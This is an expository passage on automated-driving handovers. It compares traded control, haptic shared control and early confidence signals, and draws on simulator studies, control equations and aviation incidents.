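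Drivers with less time to take over respond sooner, but they also tend to overreact and handle the car worse. With more time, they respond later, drive more steadily and have fewer accidents. The benefit eventually levels off, and a very early request can do harm because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose a variable time budget, in which the car predicts how long a particular driver will need in a particular situation and adds a margin. They consider the framework promising but say it needs more research. It would be compatible with the United Nations regulation as long as the car still waited at least the required ten seconds.

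Drivers also make their first deliberate input well before they are driving normally again. In a simulator study published in 2014, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to settle after the automation switched off. Their steering was steadier when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off because they had looked away from the road, which suggests that expecting a handover helps. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

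A car with unsteady steering usually stays in its lane, but the risk continues after the handover appears to be over. Regulation 157 requires a check that the driver is holding the wheel and paying attention, but not that the driver can steer steadily yet. By the time unsteadiness shows, the car has already released control, and only emergency systems and the optional fading assistance remain. An early request helps most if the driver takes over promptly, on an easy stretch of road. A driver who uses all the available time may still be steering unsteadily when the difficult part begins.

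### Taking over at the worst moment

The main objection to traded control is that it takes drivers out of the task while driving is easy and brings them back when it gets hard. The machine hands back control because it has reached a limit, perhaps in roadworks or heavy rain, which may be difficult for people too. After a period with almost nothing to do, the driver has to work out what is happening, decide how to respond and start steering. De Winter and colleagues quote an old description of such work as "99% boredom and 1% sudden terror".

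Abbink accepts that traded control works in airliners, but he attributes this to conditions that cars lack. Airlines select and train their pilots, who work in pairs, follow checklists, have help from air traffic control and usually have much more time to respond. De Winter replies that airlines automated flying because flying a precise route by hand for many hours would be impractical, and because automation saves fuel. He may be right about the airlines' motives, but his reply doesn't address Abbink's point about why cockpit handovers are easier to manage.

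The better reply is to give drivers more time. Petermeijer points to early experiments in which drivers often made mistakes when the time budget was short, and argues that mistakes will be uncommon when it is long. A driver told about a motorway exit half a kilometre ahead isn't taking over in an emergency. If the driver doesn't respond, the car stops, so safety no longer depends on the driver reacting in time.

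This reply works only when the machine can detect early enough that it is approaching a limit, as it often can on a motorway. Petermeijer argues that in a city nobody knows in advance how much time there will be, because a child or a badly parked van can appear at any moment. He therefore recommends either shared control in cities or traded control with the driver's hands always near the wheel. De Winter expects the problem to shrink as manufacturers study incidents and correct faults, as the aviation industry has done, but that would not help drivers whose cars reach unexpected limits today.

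Abbink also argues that even a time budget of 10 to 30 seconds would leave some problems unsolved, because drivers who rarely steer may lose the skill. Little direct evidence of this exists among users of automation, partly because a proper experiment would need to keep some people from using it for a long time. In a 1958 laboratory study, people who had learned to keep a model aeroplane on target performed worse after a break of one or two years, and took about 15 minutes to recover. They had practised for only one or eight hours, far less than most drivers, so experienced drivers may well retain more. But if driving skill did fade in a similar way, no practical time budget would be long enough for drivers to recover it.

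Abbink nevertheless agrees that traded control is the best solution once a system is reliable enough for its manufacturer to take responsibility while it is driving.

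## The case for sharing control and withdrawing it gradually

With shared control, the driver never leaves the wheel and so doesn't have to come back to it at a handover. Abbink bases his case on this. Frank Flemisch, an engineer who worked on automated vehicles at NASA, reached a similar view by thinking about horses.

### Keeping the driver's hands in the task

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) argue in *Haptic shared control* that most problems between people and automation arise because operators don't understand the machine or engineers built it without understanding the operators. They conclude that an operator should remain in control throughout, with authority shifting smoothly instead of switching abruptly. The operator should also interact with the automation continuously, get constant feedback about what it is doing and where its limits are, and benefit from it through better performance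 or less work.

With traded control, the car communicates through warnings and status lights, the driver responds by changing settings such as the following distance, and a small push on the wheel or pedal switches the function off. Abbink objects that drivers learn little about the machine from such occasional exchanges. With haptic shared control, a driver who wants to leave more room beside a parked lorry pushes the wheel a little further over. The driver can overpower the motor's resistance without switching off the guidance. The software can also use the correction to move its planned path closer to the one the driver prefers. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers who tried both systems on a test track, passing close to a parked car, preferred shared control to a system that switched off when they intervened.

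Abbink expects shared control to help most when the machine is wrong. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator had to notice that a label or symbol on a display had changed, whereas a driver whose hands are on the wheel feels a bad steering command as it begins and can resist it partly by reflex. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment by Flemisch in which the sensors failed just before a curve. Abbink also expects continuous steering to spread the work more evenly and preserve the driver's skill.

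In return, the driver gives up reading and answering messages. Abbink doesn't count this as a loss, because drivers who must supervise a traded system shouldn't do so either. His argument is therefore strongest at Level 2. At Level 3, where the driver may look away, shared control would remove the system's main attraction.

### The horse and its rider

*The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) begins by comparing a cyclist and a policeman on a horse in a crowded park. The cyclist does not know the park and has to keep stopping to read a map, because it is hard to read and steer through the crowd at the same time. The policeman can attend to other things because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, and he can feel its movements through the saddle and reins. If the horse is unsure of the way, it may slow down and look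 for a clear path while trying to involve the rider again.

Flemisch and his co-authors hoped that the horse metaphor would do for automated vehicles what the desktop metaphor had done for personal computers, by giving people a rough idea of how the system behaves that they could refine through use. On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own way and the rider can briefly concentrate on something else, but still holds the reins and can tighten them at any moment. In a vehicle, the machine has little authority on a tight rein and a lot on a loose one. The names are easy to get backwards because the steering wheel or stick is stiffer on a "loose" rein.

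The 2003 paper suggests that a person could take the lead by gripping the controls firmly. Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues proposed a design metaphor of this kind for highly automated aircraft. Abbink and colleagues describe one flight-simulator version in which the stick was stiff around the position chosen by the automation. If the pilot kept up a firm input, the system switched to "tight rein", which made the stick softer. The automation could then offer to switch back.

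A system with two rein settings has two modes, so a pilot could still be mistaken about which one is active. Flemisch and colleagues left open whether the two settings should be distinct modes or the ends of a continuous range. They also left open whether the person and the machine should ever have equal authority, or whether the lead should pass directly from one to the other.

De Winter complains that the metaphor gives no guidance on how to build anything, and adds that riding takes considerable skill and may be the most dangerous of all recreational activities. The 2003 paper also warns that horses need vigilance and riders need substantial training. It recommends two-way communication and a strong element of touch, but does not specify how stiff a wheel should be or how quickly its stiffness should change. De Winter is therefore right that the metaphor lacks building instructions, but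 engineers have since built systems from it. *Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* describes prototypes and reports pilot data, but designers need equations to work out the forces.

### How the motor and the driver share the wheel

The software first works out the steering-wheel angle that would keep the car on its planned path. This is the reference angle, θ_ref. An automatic car could simply turn the wheel to that angle. Under haptic shared control, the software compares it with the wheel's actual angle, θ, and converts the difference into a torque:

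T_machine = K(θ_ref − θ)

The motor behaves like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the reference angle. K is the spring's stiffness, here in newton metres per degree, and Abbink and colleagues call it the level of haptic authority. The wheel settles where the driver's torque and the motor's together balance the pull of the tyres back towards the centre. The driver steers alone when K is zero, and the car in effect steers automatically when K is so high that nobody can overpower the spring.

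The motorway bend from the earlier example, with a radius of 1,000 metres at 108 km/h, shows what happens as K falls. Suppose the car needs the wheel at 8 degrees to follow the bend, and the tyres pull it back with 0.2 newton metres per degree, so holding it there takes 1.6 newton metres. The software sets the reference angle at 10 degrees, because the tyres' pull makes the wheel settle short of it. With K at 0.8, the motor supplies 0.8 × (10 − 8) = 1.6 newton metres, and the driver doesn't have to add anything. The machine then starts to withdraw, and K falls by 0.2 every second. All these figures are illustrative.

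| Time since the fade began (s) | K (Nm per degree) | Motor's torque if the driver holds 8° (Nm) | Driver's torque at 8° (Nm) | Wheel angle if the driver does nothing | Drift if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 8.0° | 0 cm |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 7.5° | 1 cm |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.7° | 8 cm |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 5.0° | 30 cm |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0° | 89 cm |

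As the motor's torque fades, a driver who holds the wheel at 8 degrees has to supply another 0.4 newton metres every second, until the driver is supplying all the torque. If the driver does nothing, the car reaches the edge of its lane after about four seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds when the motor's torque is removed all at once in the same bend.

The inattentive driver gets little warning in the first half of that time, however, even though K fades steadily. After two seconds K has halved, but the car has moved only 8 centimetres. Most of the drift comes in the last second. The calculation also keeps the reference angle fixed at 10 degrees. A real system would probably increase it as the car drifted, which would hide the withdrawal for longer.

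The starting value of K is a compromise, because a stiffer spring gives more help when the software is right but takes more strength to overrule when it is wrong. If the software wrongly sets a reference angle of 10 degrees on a straight road, the driver needs 8 newton metres to keep the wheel straight when K is 0.8, but only 2 when K is 0.2. Abbink and colleagues found that designers of systems with a fixed K usually seemed to choose it by trial and error.

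A spring also exerts no torque when the wheel is at the reference angle, so a driver who matches the software's steering feels nothing from the motor, even if K is high. The controller in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* (Zwaan, 2018) avoids this by supplying, as well as the spring's torque, 80% of the torque needed to follow the planned path, whether or not the driver has strayed from it.

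### Mixing commands in a computer

With input mixing, the computer combines the two steering commands before they reach the tyres:

u = (1 − a)u_human + a·u_machine

Here *a* is the machine's share of authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.8, the machine commands 10 degrees to the right, and the driver holds the wheel straight. The tyres then turn as though the wheel were at 8 degrees to the right, although it hasn't moved. The driver may feel nothing and can discover the machine's share only from how the car moves.

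It is also harder for the driver to judge how far to turn the wheel to overrule the machine. To make the car go straight, the driver would have to turn the wheel 40 degrees to the left, since 0.2 × 40 cancels 0.8 × 10. If *a* then fell to 0.4 while the driver held that position, the car would receive a command of 20 degrees to the left. With haptic shared control, holding the wheel straight always keeps the tyres straight, and changes in K affect only the effort this takes.

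Abbink and colleagues object to input mixing mainly because it changes how the vehicle responds to the operator's own movements. They expect operators to lose the feel for the vehicle that they would need if the automation failed. But they acknowledge that researchers had not studied these long-term effects.

Adding forces to the controls doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In an experimental flight director that Abbink and colleagues describe, the aircraft followed the computer's commands when the pilot kept the stick centred. The pilot felt those commands as forces to resist, and could add his or her own command by moving the stick. With guidance forces on a steering wheel, by contrast, a driver who agrees with the force can go along with it.

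One advantage of mixing is that it weakens the effect of a bad human input. With *a* at 0.8, a startled driver who jerks the wheel by 50 degrees contributes only 10 degrees to the final command. De Winter worries about this sort of error, though he would remove the driver's input altogether.

### Rules for changing the machine's share

A designer has to decide whether the system or the operator changes K or *a*. Researchers call the automation adaptive if the system makes the change and adaptable if the operator does. Abbink and colleagues consider both possible with haptic shared control.

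Elapsed time is the simplest basis for a handover. K falls on a fixed schedule, as in the motorway example, so a driver can learn what to expect. But K falls just as quickly when the driver is looking at a phone as when the driver is already steering.

A system can instead respond to the safety margin. Abbink's group built an accelerator pedal that stiffened as the car got closer to the one ahead, and also tried a steering wheel that stiffened as the car approached the edge of its lane. With the wheel, drivers kept to their lane better but sometimes fought it because they preferred a different path. Zwaan mentions another controller, by Petermeijer, that gave no guidance in the middle of the lane and switched on near the edges. Drivers disliked the sudden changes, and the car tended to weave around the switching point.

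Zwaan's own controller changed the stiffness smoothly, using the time left before the car would cross a lane boundary. Above two seconds, K stayed at its minimum. Below that, it rose along part of a cosine curve until it reached three times the minimum at the boundary:

K = K_min + K_added[1 + cos((t + 2)π/4)], for *t* between 0 and 2 seconds

K_added is the largest extra stiffness, here twice K_min. With one second left, the controller has applied only 29% of it, so most of the increase comes in the final second. Zwaan chose the two-second threshold because earlier research found that drivers on a straight road start correcting about 1.3 seconds before they would leave the lane. Nearly all start within the last two seconds, so the extra stiffness should rarely interfere with drivers who are doing well.

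Fourteen people drove with the adaptive controller in a simulator at about 86 km/h. They also drove with no assistance, with a low fixed stiffness, and with a high fixed stiffness. One version of the adaptive controller stiffened the wheel in both directions, and the other only against steering towards the nearer danger. On straight roads, driver and motor opposed each other with less torque under both versions than under the high fixed stiffness. In wide curves, drivers spent 30% of their time opposing the high-stiffness controller and an average of 11% opposing the other controllers.

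Every kind of haptic help increased the smallest safety margins compared with driving unaided, but the adaptive versions did no better than a low fixed stiffness, except for one of them in narrow curves. Drivers did not rate the adaptive versions as significantly more useful or satisfying either. The lack of a clearer safety gain may be partly because the planned path cut the curves more sharply than most drivers did, so following it more closely didn't make the car safer.

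Other rules respond to the driver's actions. In one system from Abbink's group, the software switches its planned path to the next lane if the driver pushes the wheel hard enough during a lane change. The driver feels resistance, like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator reduces it. For sudden obstacles, the group reduced K around the steering angle that would lead straight into the obstacle, so that the driver could easily turn either way and then get help along the chosen path. In a simulator, drivers with this help crashed less than in manual driving and responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner. This comparison doesn't show whether an automatic swerve would have done better.

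A driver's grip could also set the level of authority, as a rider's does in the horse metaphor. Hilte (2017) based a design on this idea in *Adaptable Haptic Shared Control based on Grip Force*. Abbink and colleagues say that any such signal has to show that the driver is both willing and able to change the level of authority. A firm grip could mean that the driver is ready to take the lead or that the driver is frightened.

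Rules based on safety margins cause a particular problem in handovers because they give the machine more authority as danger approaches. This is useful if the driver has made a mistake and the machine can still locate the lane. In the motorway example, however, the machine is withdrawing because its camera can no longer detect the markings. If it calculates the time to lane crossing from the same camera, it could increase its authority based on a failing measurement. A margin rule therefore needs a separate check on whether the machine's road data are still good enough.

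### A handover modelled as a game

Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, let the driver's performance determine how much authority the machine keeps. They treat the driver and the machine as two players in a differential game, a mathematical model in which each player acts continuously on the same changing system. Both apply torque to the steering wheel. Each has a cost to minimise, which grows with deviations from the planned path and with steering effort. Leaving out a term for the final state, the cost for player *i* is:

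J_i = ½∫(x̃ᵀQ_i x̃ + R_i u_i²)dt

Here x̃ is the car's deviation from its desired state, which includes position and heading, and u_i is player i's torque. Q_i sets the penalty for deviations and R_i the penalty for effort. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could lower its own cost by changing its strategy alone.

The system transfers control by changing the penalties for deviating from the path instead of weakening the motor directly. The driver's penalty becomes αQ_D and the machine's (1 − α)Q_A, where Q_D and Q_A are their full values and α is the driver's share of authority. As α rises, the machine's penalty for deviation shrinks relative to the effort of correcting it, so the machine applies less torque. The planned handover raises α from 0 to 1.

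The paper compares six rules for α. The table shows the driver's share of control at three points in a five-second transition. The exponential and sigmoid rules each contain a constant that sets their steepness, and the table's values for these two rules are illustrative.

| Rule | After 1 s | After 2.5 s | After 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step: all authority passes at the start | 100% | 100% | 100% |
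| Linear: authority passes at a constant rate | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Sigmoid: slow start, fast middle, slow end | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Exponential: fast start, then slower | 45% | 78% | 91% |
| Cooperative: equal shares throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Adaptive: less for the driver as errors grow | 0–50% | 0–50% | 0–50% |

In the adaptive rule, the driver's share of authority is α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ε_y + k₂ε_ψ, 1), where ε_y is the car's distance from its path, ε_ψ is its heading error, and k₁ and k₂ set how much each error reduces the driver's share. A driver who follows the path perfectly has half the authority. If the errors grow large enough, the driver's share falls to zero and the machine takes over again.

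Shehmar and colleagues tested the rules on simulated lane changes at 120 km/h. The step produced the highest error score. For a double lane change, in which the car avoids an obstacle and returns to its lane, equal sharing reduced the score by 10.64% compared with the step, and the adaptive rule reportedly reduced it by a further 14.44%. For the one driver whose steering the paper examines in detail, the adaptive rule also roughly halved the range of steering inputs.

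The researchers simulated these takeovers using mathematical models of ten drivers aged 23 to 32. They fitted each model to data from one person driving a set path by hand in a simulator. The models are given the planned path and the state of the car, and they don't account for distractions, such as looking at a phone, or for startled reactions, such as grabbing the wheel. The results therefore can't show whether real drivers would notice or understand a changing share of authority. Shehmar and colleagues leave testing the takeovers with people to future work.

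The design of the comparison also gives sharing an advantage. Under the step rule, the machine stopped helping at the start of the transition, while under the others it kept steering for up to five more seconds of a difficult manoeuvre. A supporter of traded control would have let the driver prepare during those five seconds and released control at the end. The error score also includes the driver's steering angle, which favours rules under which the machine steers more.

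The adaptive transition ends with a jump in the driver's authority. The formula never gives the driver more than half, but when the five seconds are over, the algorithm gives the driver all of it, even if the car is off its path. A version for real cars would need a way to finish the handover gradually and a decision about what to do if the driver isn't ready. The tests do show that the machine's help can make a modelled driver's lane change smoother when the machine has the right path.

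### What sharing does for ordinary driving

On an ordinary road, haptic help brings the car a few centimetres closer to the lane centre, which De Winter considers a small return. It can also reduce the demand on drivers' vision. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Griffiths and Gillespie in which haptic steering cut that demand by about 29% and improved lane-following by at least 30%.

De Winter's objection that people tend to drive faster with haptic steering is based on a simulator study by Melman and colleagues, in which speed rose by about 7%. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would be about 15% longer, which matters more in an emergency than a centimetre of lane position. The study's remedy is weaker guidance at high speed, which is another rule for changing authority. De Winter would instead use traded control, with a system that makes speeding impossible.

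Abbink claims that driver and machine together can do better than either alone. In a 2012 study by Mulder and colleagues, people using haptic steering kept to their lane better than people steering by hand, and better than the same system with nobody holding the wheel. But the system used weak forces meant to assist a driver. A car designed to steer itself would use much stronger forces and could outperform a person. The study therefore doesn't show that adding a driver would improve the best available controller.

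For Abbink, the small gains in comfort and accuracy give drivers a reason to stay involved until the machine makes an error. His case doesn't rest on these gains in routine performance, but they still matter because his guidelines require the operator to benefit.

His case also depends on drivers catching more errors. In 2011, Abbink and colleagues described both this and the idea that haptic guidance preserves skill as unproven hypotheses. They noted that most experimenters compared shared control with manual driving, not with other automation, and assumed that the guidance system was perfect. In the 2022 debate, Petermeijer found the argument plausible but said there was still little evidence that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged. He warned that after long use, drivers might stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel.

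## The case for announcing falling confidence early

A driver with hands on the wheel may still not be paying attention, and ten seconds' notice may not be enough for a driver who doesn't know what is going wrong. Supporters of the third position think people who argue over trading and sharing control neglect what the operator knows before a handover begins. If the operator already knows that the automation is near its limits, either kind of handover should be safer.

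### Poor feedback, not too much automation

This argument goes back to the psychologist Donald Norman, who wrote about mode errors. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he blamed the difficulties of automated cockpits and factories on poor feedback, not on too much automation. Autopilots could do most of a pilot's work but could not handle every abnormal situation, and they gave the crew little information about how well they were working. Norman thought that designers left feedback out because the automation worked well without it.

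One of his examples comes from a captain's report to NASA in 1987. The aircraft had levelled off at 35,000 feet with the autopilot on. Fuel was leaking from one wing, and as the two sides went out of balance, the autopilot slowly turned the control wheel to keep the aircraft level. None of the three crew members noticed. Then the second officer mentioned that the fuel level was dropping in a tank he wasn't using. The captain sent him to look at the wing, and then saw that the wheel had turned to the right. By the time they confirmed the leak, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

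Norman imagines the same flight with the first officer flying by hand instead of using the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", without identifying the fault or asking the captain to take over. The second officer didn't understand the fuel reading either, but mentioning it was enough to make the captain investigate.

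To show that automation isn't the cause, Norman describes a crash in which it played no part. In 1979 a commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod because the captain had become incapacitated. The first officer called out the low approach and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. United Airlines had earlier tested the same situation in a simulator by having captains pretend to be incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

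These cases show that failing to report a problem is dangerous whether a person or an automatic system is flying. But feedback may not solve every problem of automation. Norman accepts that relying on automatic systems may also erode manual skills, and a pilot who is warned early still needs those skills to fly the aircraft.

The leaking aircraft is also a problem for Abbink's idea that a moving control keeps the operator informed. The wheel was turning in front of the crew, but they did not notice. When Norman took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position again, even though he had read the report. A driver holding the wheel might have felt the change that a pilot sitting near it did not see.

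Norman admitted that nobody knew how to build an autopilot that made useful remarks. A programmer could easily make the autopilot report a growing fuel imbalance, but the next problem would involve a different system and symptom. He also thought the usual solution, an alarm on each instrument that sounds at a single threshold, was unreliable and overused. Attempts at more conversational systems tended to irritate crews the way a back-seat driver does.

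### Four kinds of early notice

Later designers have mostly tried something simpler than conversation. Many of their designs use the system's confidence, its estimate of how likely it is to do its job properly, and some show its uncertainty instead. The main designs differ in what they tell the operator and how the operator should respond.

| Design | What the operator learns | What the operator should do | Does a handover follow? |
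|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous confidence display | How well the automation is coping now | Watch more closely as the reading falls | Not necessarily |
| Graded alerts | How likely a critical event is | Respond more urgently at each grade | More likely at higher grades |
| Monitoring request | A takeover may soon be necessary | Stop other activities and watch, but leave the automation on | Sometimes |
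| Advance notice of a planned handover | When or where the automation will stop | Finish other activities and be ready by then | Yes |

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) distinguishes monitoring requests from two-step takeover requests. A two-step request is a mild signal followed by an urgent one, and the driver always has to take over. After a monitoring request, the danger may pass and the driver can go back to reading.

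In the motorway example, the lane markings start to fade at second 0 and the camera loses them at second 10. A continuous display would show falling confidence from the start, but only to a driver who looked at it. Graded alerts might begin with a soft tone at second 3 and add a sharper one at second 7. A monitoring request at second 0 would have the driver watching the road within a few seconds, and the car could cancel the request if the markings improved at second 5. The car could give advance notice only if its map already showed the worn markings.

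A monitoring request changes the driver's duties while the car goes on driving as before. Lu describes it as a temporary drop from Level 3 to Level 2. A driver who misses the request is therefore mistaken about the current mode.

### Pilots with a fallible adviser

Some early evidence about confidence displays comes from computer aids that only gave advice. They were designed to help pilots detect and respond to ice, which can cause a stall, in which the wings or tail lose lift. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had one that described the icing, and nine had one that recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, the pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and recommendations did more harm than descriptions.

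A pilot who knows only that an aid is right most of the time can't tell whether it is right at a given moment. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested an aid that showed how its confidence changed during the flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current confidence and the recent trend.

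The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. The trend display comes close to Norman's first officer, because it shows both how bad a problem is and that it is getting worse. But these pilots were already flying the approach and thinking about ice, so the experiment doesn't show whether the display would get the attention of someone who was reading.

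### Drivers with a confidence display

Drivers have responded to much cruder signals. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013), the instrument panel showed a schematic face with an uncertain expression in unclear situations, such as when the vehicle ahead was straddling two lanes. The car gave no takeover request, so drivers had to decide whether to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision than those who hadn't.

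In a study published the same year, Helldin and colleagues used seven bars to show how well the car could drive itself. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation Transparency* that drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took over faster when necessary. A confidence display should have this effect if its readings are accurate, because drivers can save their attention for when they may need to take over.

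Kunze and colleagues ran a more detailed test with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group saw a display of a beating heart beside a number that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as the fog thickened. The display also flashed red for half a second at each increase. The other group had no display. Both groups searched for targets on a tablet until the car issued a single takeover request, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. A second vehicle was passing on the right, so simply swerving could cause another crash.

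| Measure | With the display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision after the takeover request | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the third was not. Drivers with the display reacted better, though not clearly faster, probably because they knew more about what was around them. As visibility fell, they spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road and about that much less looking at the tablet. They also answered more questions correctly when the researchers paused the simulator and asked about the traffic.

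The drivers without a display were in the same fog, but they didn't trust the car any less when visibility was poor, and they kept working on the tablet at the same rate. Visible signs of worsening conditions may not help a driver who has stopped looking for them.

However, the experiment's conditions favored the display. The displayed heart rate followed visibility exactly, and the emergency came when the rate was highest. Kunze and colleagues varied only the fog, so the results don't show how drivers would cope if the car met a stopped vehicle on a clear day while the display showed a calm heart rate of 50.

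### Asking drivers to look up

With a monitoring request, drivers don't need to pay attention until it arrives. Lu and colleagues tested one in a simulator with 41 drivers, but later excluded three, mostly because of simulator sickness. The car drove itself through a town at 50 km/h while the driver played a game on a tablet.

In one drive, the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before every pedestrian crossing. A recorded voice said "Please monitor" and a yellow eye appeared on the instrument panel. At two of the five crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle. The car issued a takeover request and stopped driving itself five seconds before it would have hit them. In another drive, drivers got only the takeover request. Half the drivers did the drives in the opposite order.

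Drivers looked at the road an average of 1.85 seconds after the monitoring request, and the slowest took 3.84 seconds. When the takeover request came, they were watching the road in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without the earlier request. Many had put their hands on the wheel without being asked. With the monitoring request, drivers braked 0.44 seconds sooner on average, and the smallest time to collision rose from 2.56 to 2.83 seconds. Lu calculates that 0.44 seconds of extra braking at 8 m/s² reduces a car's speed by 13 km/h, which could considerably improve a pedestrian's chance of survival.

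The earlier request didn't make drivers jumpy. They braked unnecessarily only once in 114 approaches to crossings without pedestrians, and they spent about as much time on the game between crossings as in the other drive. They reported less workload and more confidence in the system, and 31 of the 38 preferred having both requests.

Some of the benefit may come from having 12 seconds' notice instead of five. A takeover request at 12 seconds might have worked as well, but the car would then have given up control at every crossing, including the three where nobody was waiting. The advantage of a monitoring request is that the car can issue it before anyone knows whether the driver will be needed. The version Lu tested relied on location alone, and a car can find crossings on a detailed map long before its camera could detect a pedestrian.

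Kunze's and Lu's experiments used abrupt handovers throughout and varied only what drivers knew beforehand. They support the claim that early information makes an abrupt handover safer, but because neither tested a gradual handover, they can't show that information matters more than how authority passes to the driver.

### When the display becomes another task

A continuous display gives the driver one more thing to watch. In Kunze's study, drivers spent 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat before the takeover request. They found fewer targets on the tablet than the other group, even when uncertainty was at its lowest, and reported more effort. In interviews, they particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. In an earlier study by Large and colleagues, people who used such a display for longer missed some of the changes.

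In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 papers and concluded that existing displays of the current mode are often simple but hard to extend without overloading the user. A confidence reading would compete for space and attention with the mode labels that pilots and drivers already overlook.

Kunze and colleagues suggest displays that drivers can notice in their peripheral vision. Other researchers have tried strips of light that change colour or blink differently as uncertainty rises. Lu reports that these strips left drivers better prepared for critical situations, but cites one of the same studies as evidence that drivers may neglect a continuous display when they want to do something else. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) describes a head-up display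 that projects the driver's other task into the view ahead, with three kinds of uncertainty signal meant to draw the driver's gaze back to the road.

Drivers can feel a vibrating seat or steering wheel wherever they are looking. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found several such designs, but designers mostly used sound and vibration to support a visual display. Vibration is a natural way to mark the moment when the automation's confidence drops. It seems less suitable for showing confidence continuously, because a seat that vibrated gently for half an hour would soon annoy drivers or go unnoticed.

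### When the warnings are usually wrong

An early signal will be wrong more often than a late one because the problem has more time to go away. If most warnings lead to nothing, people stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Lu cites a study by Tijerina and colleagues that found this effect when a car frequently reported low confidence in its lane tracking but drivers had no need to act. Naujoks and colleagues found it with false alarms from an advisory warning system.

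The drivers in Lu's experiment had good reason to take monitoring requests seriously, because pedestrians appeared at two crossings out of five. Real roads would be much less eventful. Suppose a driver passes ten crossings a day and has to take over at one in a thousand. In 100 days, the driver would look up unnecessarily 999 times for each time they had to take over. A 90-minute experiment can't show whether people would still look up on day 99. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study of mode awareness in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

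One reply is that the system should signal only when the operator should do something different. A driver might not know what to do when a displayed heart rate changes from 80 to 110, but the response to "Please monitor" is obvious. Lu's results fit this idea, since drivers looked up when asked and otherwise carried on playing. But Kunze's drivers gradually adjusted their trust and their work on the tablet across several levels, so they used the finer readings. Neither study compared a continuous display with a monitoring request.

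Tying signals to actions can be risky. In the icing experiment with 27 pilots, wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong descriptions. But the harm depends on the action. A pilot who responds to the wrong kind of icing may lose control of the aircraft, whereas a driver who looks up unnecessarily misses a few seconds of a game. It therefore makes sense for early, uncertain signals to call only for actions that do little harm if the signal is wrong.

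Explaining the signal may help too. In a 2023 driving study, *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, a voice or figure in the car gave drivers information about takeovers. When drivers had to ask for the information, they obeyed fewer takeover requests when it was 67% accurate than when it was always right. When the agent immediately explained what was happening and why, lower accuracy did not have this effect. But a driver who keeps obeying an unreliable system isn't necessarily safer.

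### When high confidence invites the driver to relax

Drivers who look up when confidence is low may look away when it is high, as drivers with Helldin's seven-bar display did. The display is partly meant to allow this. But it becomes dangerous if the reading stays high while the automation is failing, because the display then gives the driver a reason not to look. Norman wrote in a later essay on automated cars that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, since people who supervise it for hundreds of hours learn to expect it to work.

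In Kunze's experiment, even at the lowest uncertainty, drivers with the heartbeat trusted the car no more than the others did, and they spent less of their effort on the tablet. This is somewhat reassuring, but the drivers drove for only 20 minutes and knew that the researchers were studying them.

Drivers adjust their monitoring to how dangerous a drive seems. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had people drive a simulated Level 3 car under low and then high risk. Participants monitored the automation less and took over less often when the risk was low. After an automation failure, their trust dropped at once but later recovered completely. The car had no confidence display, but the results suggest that a single failure wouldn't permanently stop drivers from relying on a high confidence reading.

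Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, point out that most researchers show information continuously to keep trust at the right level, and very few try to detect when it has gone wrong. They instead give a cue only when the operator seems to trust the system too much or too little. In their experiment, every type of cue improved trust calibration compared with no cue. To use this method, a car would need good evidence of what the driver believed, and drivers' behaviour is an unreliable guide to that.

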